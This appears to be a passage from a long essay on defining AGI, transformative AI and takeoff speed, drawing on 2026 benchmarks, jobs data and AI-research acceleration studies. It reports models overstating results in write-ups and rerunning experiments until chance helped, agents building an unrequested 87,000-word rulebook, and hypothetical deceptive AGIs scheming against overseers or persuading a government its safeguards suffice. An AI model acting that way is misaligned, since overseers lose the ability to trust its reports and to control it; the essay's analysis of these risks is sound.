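The gaps Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgment. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them itself. He wasn't always sure whether to blame Fable or his own instructions.

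A Chinese news report on the essay, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句"打磨"，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes how Fable and a group of other AI agents built 328 virtual worlds of very mixed quality in two days. Mollick told Fable to stop making new ones and polish those it had. A few days later, he discovered that the agents had set up an internal bureaucracy to handle the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules. Mollick worries about Fable's sense of proportion, because it can carry a very complicated task through to the end but doesn't stop when it should.

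Mollick calls such a system "Jagged AGI". He had used the same phrase for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those models were unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to find out where they worked. By November 2026 he thought simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem. The label fits both generations because it describes the unevenness of a system's abilities but not their level. Someone who knows only that a model is a jagged AGI can't tell whether to check its work for factual errors or poor taste.

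### Drop the word or score it

Toner wants to abandon the term because, beyond being vague, it can hide disagreement. Three people can agree that AGI is coming when one means o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. They won't discover that they disagree, and may plan for very different events. She thinks the term had stopped being useful by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways.

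She suggests asking what the speaker is using the word "AGI" for. People often use it to predict that life will change once AI passes some point, and then they should name the point. Others mean only that AI still has a long way to go, and they can just say "far more capable than what we have today." This approach would have improved the September announcements. If Brockman had said only that Astra could use a computer about as well as a person, reporters could have checked the claim.

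The case for keeping the word is that a scored or graded definition can also be checked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions by how well they can settle a claim that AGI has arrived, and rates the approach based on human intelligence tests highly for stating exactly which people AI has to match. Applied to the systems of 2025, that approach gives a plain answer: they were not AGI, because they didn't match a well-educated adult in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores also show where progress had happened:

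| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

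DeepMind's levels offer something similar. "Competent AGI" is a much clearer claim than "AGI", and someone who makes it can agree with others that Exceptional AGI is still to come. The levels help when people disagree about the cutoff, but they help less with a dispute between Chollet and OpenAI, who want to measure different things.

Even on a single scale, the levels may be too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by how many kinds of task an agent has mastered in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as "narrow" or "general".

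Psychologists have long used composite scores. People who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in the others, so a person's total is a fair guide to their separate abilities. This may not be true of AI. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory, so its total is a poor guide to either. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total "could be misleading" for this reason, giving the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

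Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to repair the total instead. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so he replaced it with the generalised mean:

score = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, when p = −1. A system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another gets 62.5 by the ordinary average, 50 by the geometric mean and 40 by the harmonic mean. A system that scores 62.5 in both domains gets 62.5 by all three.

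Fourati averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58 per cent, his figure for its ordinary average, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's fell from 27 to 7. He took some encouragement from how close GPT-5's new score was to its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests are not on a common scale.

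The repair also depends on an arbitrary choice. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its true geometric mean is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A floor of one in a thousand would double that figure with no change in the model.

### Equal scores, different risks

Suppose two AI systems each have full marks in nine of the ten domains. The first has no long-term memory storage, and the second can't process sound. Both score 90 per cent. Fourati's formula also gives them the same score, because it treats all domains alike and each system has one zero.

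The deaf system would be much more worrying as a long-term schemer. It could learn its overseers' habits and adjust its plan over several months, and it could read nearly everything it needed. The forgetful system would have to start afresh each time or rely on notes, but it would be better at telephone fraud, which requires listening to the victim. Which system is more dangerous therefore depends on the kind of harm, just as whether the farmer or the surgeon is richer depends on whether we measure wealth or income.

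Giving memory more weight than hearing would put the deaf system ahead of the forgetful one on the overall score. That ranking is right for scheming but wrong for fraud, and no choice of weights can be right for both. The notes complicate the comparison a little, since developers already use long prompts and external databases to make up for poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and brittle. Even so, a forgetful system with well-organized notes could be more dangerous than one would expect from its memory score.

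Graded levels have the same weakness. A Competent AGI must reach the median of skilled adults at most tasks, and it may be superhuman at any of the others. One such system might excel at chemical engineering and another at ethical reasoning. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it becomes skilled at chemical engineering well before ethical reasoning. Yet they also assign typical risks to each level and expect most extreme risks to appear at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. Those assignments hold only if the dangerous skills improve at roughly the same pace as the rest.

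According to Fortune, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a difficult cybersecurity test on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5. Android Authority reports that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra still failed most of the tasks on AutomationBench. A government that waited for AI to meet the charter's definition of AGI before preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks would have started too late.

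Publishing the full profile of scores is better than publishing only a total, because it would show the difference between the deaf system and the forgetful one. But the profile can still miss important expertise. Two systems could score the same in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains even if only one had the specialised knowledge to engineer a virus. Their paper therefore lists "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and says that such strategically important systems could arrive before or after AGI.

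Burnell and colleagues add that a profile of abilities doesn't show what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool, with a person in full control, to AI as an independent agent. People can deploy the same model at either end, so its opportunities to cause harm can vary greatly while its AGI score stays the same.

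## Transformative AI: capability, use and economic effect

A model can have extraordinary abilities and still change very little if few people use it. Most definitions of transformative AI (TAI) since Karnofsky's depend on how AI could change the world if people used it fully, so AI may meet them decades before that change happens. This limits TAI's apparent advantage over AGI as a concept for anyone who cares about impact.

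### From a revolution to a growth rate

The comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution was the shorter of two definitions that Karnofsky gave in 2016. It requires AI that "precipitates a transition" on at least that scale. By the longer one, AI qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition.
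- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is a technology such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought AI meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, but neither definition strictly implies the other. AI might be able to do most jobs while employers kept hiring people. Or it might help scientists so much that it set off a transition, even though it couldn't complete any research alone.

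The comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to apply. The world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By total growth, the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution, and existing software contributed to that growth. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant a change of "extremely large magnitude", far beyond what people usually call a fourth industrial revolution.

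Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined TAI by a growth rate instead. In her draft report on AI forecasting, TAI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from about 2.8 per cent to about 32 per cent. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, even with steam engines, electricity and computers.

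Cotra judges whether a model is TAI by the effect it would have if dropped into today's world. This matters because weaker AI may speed up the economy before the model exists. If growth had already reached 25 per cent, a model that raised it to 32 per cent would add little, but it would still count as TAI if it could have produced the whole increase by itself in today's economy.

She estimated a date by asking when somebody could afford enough computing power to train such a model. She told Filan that TAI might come sooner if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if developers lacked the right data. This method estimates when the software would arrive, and the faster growth would come later, after people had put it to use.

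Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels:

| Level | Change that AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
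| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A change is practically irreversible if no group that wanted to undo it would have the means. For instance, nobody could now abolish electricity without causing many deaths. Only the top level matches what Open Philanthropy meant, so two people who both expect "transformative AI" by 2030 may disagree about whether the world will then resemble the 1920s after electrification or something far stranger.

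The levels need not come in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but didn't lead directly to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also say AI could become radically transformative without passing through the lower levels, in which case no lesser transformation would come first as a warning.

### What AI could do and what it has done

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions use the word "potential", so, like Cotra's, they count AI as transformative if it could bring about the change. Karnofsky's short definition requires the change to happen. His longer definition is mostly about what AI can do, but two of its descriptions also require a transition to follow.

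Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* calls TAI well defined and defends it as a useful milestone because it focuses on AI's impact on society. Karnofsky's short definition does focus on impact, which is an advantage. Cotra's does so much less, because software could meet her definition on the day its developers finished training it, before it had affected anyone.

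Karnofsky's verb "precipitates" causes a further problem, because it can exclude systems that were capable of transforming the world but were superseded before they did. Suppose that the AI systems of January 2025 would take ten years to transform the world if progress stopped there, and that those of January 2026 would take only one. Progress continues, and the world is transformed by January 2027. The 2026 systems precipitated the transition, so by the short definition they are transformative and the 2025 systems are not.

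A system released in year t that needs D years to transform the world would finish in year t + D. The system that finishes first brings about the transition, and it may not be the most capable one. If the systems released in January 2027 needed only six months, they would finish in July 2027, after the 2026 systems had already finished. Whether a system is transformative therefore depends partly on what its developers' competitors release the following year. If progress had ended in 2025, that year's systems would have become transformative in 2035 without gaining any new abilities.

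The term "transformative AI" (TAI) is more useful with a limit on how long a system may take to transform the world. Some forecasters think existing AI could do so given enough decades. If they are right, then without a limit TAI is already here, and the term would no longer be useful for deciding what to prepare for. The 2025 systems qualify under a ten-year limit, but only the 2026 systems qualify under a two-year limit. Cotra in effect set such a limit when she told Filan that the economy would have doubled "within a couple of years" of the model's arrival.

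But the time limit makes the definition depend on adoption again, although it was supposed to be about ability. How long a given system needs depends on hospitals, factories and regulators as well as on the system itself.

### Normal technology and its speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades. They make their case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that describes AI as "normal technology". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technology, so AI could reach Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level and still fit their description.

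They separate progress in methods, such as a better language model, from the development of applications and from adoption. Each has its own speed limit. They think progress in methods may slow because researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect better ones, as the field did with neural networks for decades. This limit matters least to their argument, which they say would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

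Applications take longer to develop where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the task. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data for further improvement, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Knowledge that nobody has written down also slows development, since developers may have to repeat the learning in every industry and sometimes in every organisation.

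Adoption is slower still in high-stakes settings. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution can be wise in such settings. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data included part of the answer.

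Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread much faster than electricity because computers and networks are already in place. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a free product may be available to everyone at once, but people still need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

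### When AI does the work of adoption

The main weakness in comparing AI with electric motors is that AI may be able to do much of the work of adopting it, such as rewriting old software, documenting procedures and training staff, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. Adoption could therefore speed up as AI improves, even if people adapt no faster than earlier generations did.

How much AI can speed up adoption depends on the parts of the process it can't speed up. A hospital might need ten years to adopt a new system, six for work that AI could do and four for clinical trials and official approval. If AI did its part ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.6 years. Even if AI did its part instantly, adoption would still take four years. So the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is strong for software companies, where adoption requires little besides work that AI could do,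 and weaker for hospitals.

Cotra describes a more radical scenario, which doesn't depend on existing businesses adopting AI. She told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. She thinks such systems could direct people to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two run the mines and factories needed to make more robots and chips. Bottlenecks might keep growth from reaching 1,000 per cent a year, but she sees no reason to think they would hold it to 2 per cent, or even 10.

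That answer depends on AI replacing nearly the whole chain of production. If people still had to do one essential step, such as approving new mines, that step would limit the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep many such steps, because companies that lose control of their AI will make expensive mistakes. Cotra's side can reply that growth rates have risen before, from perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC to about 2 per cent today. The historical record fits both views, which is partly why estimates of AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to thousands of per cent a year.

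People also hold views about AI's capabilities and its economic effects that are hard to reconcile. Cotra described a panel of ten people, about seven of whom expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything people can do. Eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about this, some panellists retreated to a much weaker idea of AGI. Someone who expected slow adoption could have kept both answers.

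### Mathematics and payrolls in 2026

Research-level mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra's score was nearly perfect, is about as favourable a field as AI will find. Proofs are easy to check and don't require new factories, and failed attempts harm nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that tasks that are easy to score tend to be the least like professional work, citing GPT-4's high marks on the bar exam. Astra's results show how far methods have come, but they are little help in predicting how quickly a law firm or a builder will change.

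The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP for January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

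They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

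Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. This pattern is more consistent with AI as the cause than with some rival explanations. Critics blamed interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work (Fortune, 2026). But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms.

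They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that education is the real explanation or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college. Their sample has a relatively high share of large firms and exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the difference between the sample and the surveys to the education, health care and public administration sectors.

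Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no clear effect. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They looked at June, July and August 2026, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates are looking for work. The group's unemployment rate didn't jump compared with the previous four summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate almost two points higher, but that broader rate didn't increase significantly either.

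Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a teacher widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's comparison could also miss an effect that built up slowly, because AI may already have affected some of the earlier summers. A statistically insignificant change could also still be real. Together, the studies suggest that AI may have changed which jobs young people get without yet leaving many more of them out of work.

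Productivity figures are even harder to connect to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports US growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualised increase for that quarter alone, along with 0.3 per cent for manufacturing. The release does not explain the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI was contributing between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity in August 2024. An effect near the bottom of that range would be almost impossible to detect in a single year's figures.

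Under Karnofsky's short definition, TAI had plainly not arrived by late 2026, since nothing in these figures resembles 32 per cent growth. The figures don't show whether it had arrived in Cotra's sense. We would see ordinary productivity growth if AI were not yet good enough to transform the economy, but also if it were good enough and most firms had barely begun to use it. Convergence Analysis thought that "competent" AGI, in Morris and colleagues' sense, would probably be enough for TAI. If Astra is at that level, either Convergence Analysis was too optimistic or the effect has yet to come. Slow growth also offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks people could lose control of AI before the economy speeds up.

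Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring how AI affects the productivity of people who use it. Cotra favours this approach and points to a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which compared how quickly software developers worked with and without it. The developers were slower with AI. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, and the models in the trial are now well out of date. If similar trials with current models showed huge gains in many occupations while national productivity grew at 2 per cent, slow adoption would be the likelier explanation. If the trials showed only small gains, the likelier explanation would be the models' limited capabilities.

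## Takeoff: what speeds up, from when, and by what measure

The modest growth figures of 2026 aren't enough to tell whether a takeoff has begun, because "takeoff" can refer to AI's abilities as well as to the economy. Whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends on when it is said to start and end, what is measured in between, and what speed counts as fast, so people who seem to disagree about speed are often measuring different things.

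Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, from minutes for a fast takeoff to centuries for a slow one. With jagged systems, there may be no particular day on which AI reaches human level. Suppose superintelligence arrived at the start of 2028. The takeoff would have lasted more than four years if language models reached human level in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought. It would have lasted sixteen months if GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach it, and a few weeks if no system did until December 2027.

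### Explosions without a jump

Language models' progress so far is evidence against what Garfinkel calls "sudden emergence", a jump to AGI. GPT-5, for example, improved on GPT-4 in some domains and not in others. But neither model could do much AI research by itself, so their progress is little evidence for or against what he calls an "explosive aftermath", the very rapid improvement that might follow once AI can do that research.

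Progress can be continuous and still become explosive. Suppose AI's ability after t years is 10/(10 − t). It starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5, and 8 after 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability grows without limit as year 10 approaches. Yet over the first five years, the growth rate rises gradually from 10 to 20 per cent a year. In reality, something such as a shortage of chips would eventually limit progress, but AI might be far above human ability by then.

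The reverse is possible too. One missing insight could suddenly produce a human-level system, which could then improve slowly because each further gain needed a new generation of chips.

In smooth expansion, the fast part of takeoff could start before AGI, since AI could become good at AI research while it is still bad at office administration. The word "aftermath" is also misleading here, because it suggests that the fast part has to come after AGI.

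### Doublings of the world economy

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a criterion that avoids the human baseline altogether. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for Open Philanthropy, quotes it in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Takeoff is slow if gross world product (GWP) doubles over some four-year period that is complete before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Here are two invented worlds, each with an output of 100 at the start:

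| Year | Growth in world A | Output of A | Growth in world B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 115 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 18% | 136 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 21% | 164 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 25% | 205 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 40% | 287 | 8% | 125 |
| 6 | 60% | 460 | 120% | 275 |
| 7 | 100% | 920 | 100% | 551 |

World A has a slow takeoff, because output doubles over the first four years and the first one-year doubling comes only in year 7. World B has a fast takeoff, because output grows by a quarter over the first five years and then more than doubles in year 6. Output also doubles over any four-year period that includes year 6, which is why a takeoff counts as slow only if the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling.

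A "slow" takeoff would still be fast by recent standards. By Davidson's figures, the doubling of GWP that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the previous one, as in the exploding curve above. His slow takeoff therefore rules out a jump in output but allows explosive growth afterward.

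Davidson turned the idea into a ratio of each doubling time to the next. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In his example the economy doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. The step from 8 years to 2 is fast by his standard, but the whole path is slow by Christiano's standard because the two-year doubling fits inside a four-year period that ends before the one-year doubling starts. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. Ratios of 3 or 4 would be high by historical standards. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, although the agricultural revolution may have involved one above 4.

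Christiano's criterion is a clear way to state a forecast, but it provides no advance warning because nobody can apply it until output has doubled within four years or within one year.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how fast AI systems, taken together, approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world grows from significant, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to global output, to the scale of the industrial revolution.

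He mainly measures capability takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. One of his measures of impact is the time economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent a year, a pace at which he expects people to struggle to keep up.

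Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. If regulators and safety concerns kept very capable AI out of the economy, and those barriers fell over several decades, a fast capability takeoff would have a slow impact. But if people adopt more advanced systems with less delay, the effects of several generations of AI could arrive almost together. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until a misaligned AGI disempowers humanity.

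A shortage of physical capital can also hold back the economy after AI has become very capable, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same.

Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, which is sensible for an economic forecast but fits less well when AI's abilities are uneven. AI researchers earned a tiny share of the world's wages, so AI that automated all their work would barely change his measure, even if it sped up everything that came afterwards.

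### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would stop using economic growth to define takeoff speed. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines a takeoff as slower the more fully it meets five conditions:

- Warning shots: smaller failures happen before any catastrophic one, so people can learn from them.
- Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from one another and aren't all copies of one model with minor changes.
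- Risk awareness: many more people are seriously worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: many projects share in the progress.
- Craziness: the world has become strange, with new technologies changing the strategic situation.

He applied the last three to the "crucial period", which leads up to the first major point of no return (PONR). He chose the conditions because they affect what people could do about AI risk, and he accepted that they are harder to measure than GWP. He also devised two scenarios in which his definition and Christiano's lead to opposite conclusions.

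In one scenario, new technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect gross world product (GWP). People are already alarmed, because weaker systems are very profitable and research is visibly accelerating. There have been plenty of warning shots, and many projects are competing. Then somebody builds a deceptive AGI. It can neutralise its opposition much faster than factories can install robots, so the point of no return (PONR) passes before growth picks up. Soon afterwards research explodes, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, with no period of around 30 per cent in between. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion but a slow one by Kokotajlo's conditions.

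In the other, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to scale up existing designs. They produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year. Hardly any employer would pay that. But the AGI is good at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it persuades the government that its safeguards are adequate. Takeoff is fast by the strategic measure, because the PONR passes quickly and with little of the warning that the five conditions describe. It is slow by the economic measure, because the AGI's cost and the remaining restrictions hold back growth, and the economy still doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

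Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected gross world product to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could therefore use them in the months or years before far better versions exist. If he is right, the long economic delay in the first scenario is implausible. His reply is weaker against the second scenario, where the obstacle is price.

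Some of the five conditions can also hold without the others. For example, risk awareness could be high while one project holds most of the capability. Kokotajlo sees it as an advantage of his definition that it encourages people to ask which conditions will hold. It seems better to report the conditions separately than to combine them into one measure of "speed", particularly as a world could in principle meet all five within eighteen months.

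### Software, chips and factories

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on which part of AI development AI takes over. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves algorithms and training methods, and developers can run the better systems on chips they already own. In the second, AI designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to produce. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories.

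A new algorithm can take effect within weeks, but a new factory takes years to build, so the software loop could drive a fast capability takeoff that barely raised GWP. An explosion in chip production would be much easier to see in GWP, because factories and chips are part of economic output. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns software.

### Inside Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current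 acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the data also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

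If METR is roughly right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Better software in turn requires labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

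pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if compute stays the same. Cotra raises the labour multiple to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelve.

The answer is sensitive to Cotra's assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. Under that assumption, labour has to rise 6.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If labour has a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, it has to rise only 3.7-fold.

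METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more controlled but far narrower result. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, then gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The study compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either helped compared with having no AI.

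### Better experiments and new ideas

Two studies from October 2026 tested AI researchers without a human team around them, and they point in different directions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model under test could only describe experiments. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked on eight tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

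The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But the quality of the models' final results, measured relative to the experts, had doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

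The trends in time saved and quality gained come from the same runs, but they can differ because scores tend to rise more slowly later in a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95 per cent of their final score after 20 hours and needs 20 more for the rest. A model that is only slightly better throughout might reach the expert's final score at hour 20. It would count as twice as efficient, even if its own final score was just 5 per cent higher. Whether *TasteVal* contains evidence of a takeoff depends on whether time saved or quality gained matters more for AI research. A lab that can use the saved time for further experiments would care about time saved, unless those experiments stop producing new findings.

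In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI set a harder problem. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training. Neither model had seen a recent paper on one such technique, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain, and it seems to have copied older methods. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the results in their write-ups.

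Newer models had probably learned about the technique in training but still didn't fully match it, which suggests that part of the difficulty is carrying out ideas. But this evidence comes from one problem, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly models have been improving.

The two results are compatible because *TasteVal* supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score, while Epoch's test requires a useful new method. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, which weakens this as evidence against the models.

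*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 77 per cent for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that people went on to write, and found that models were better at finding a field's general directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. Neither result shows how fast this kind of judgment is improving.

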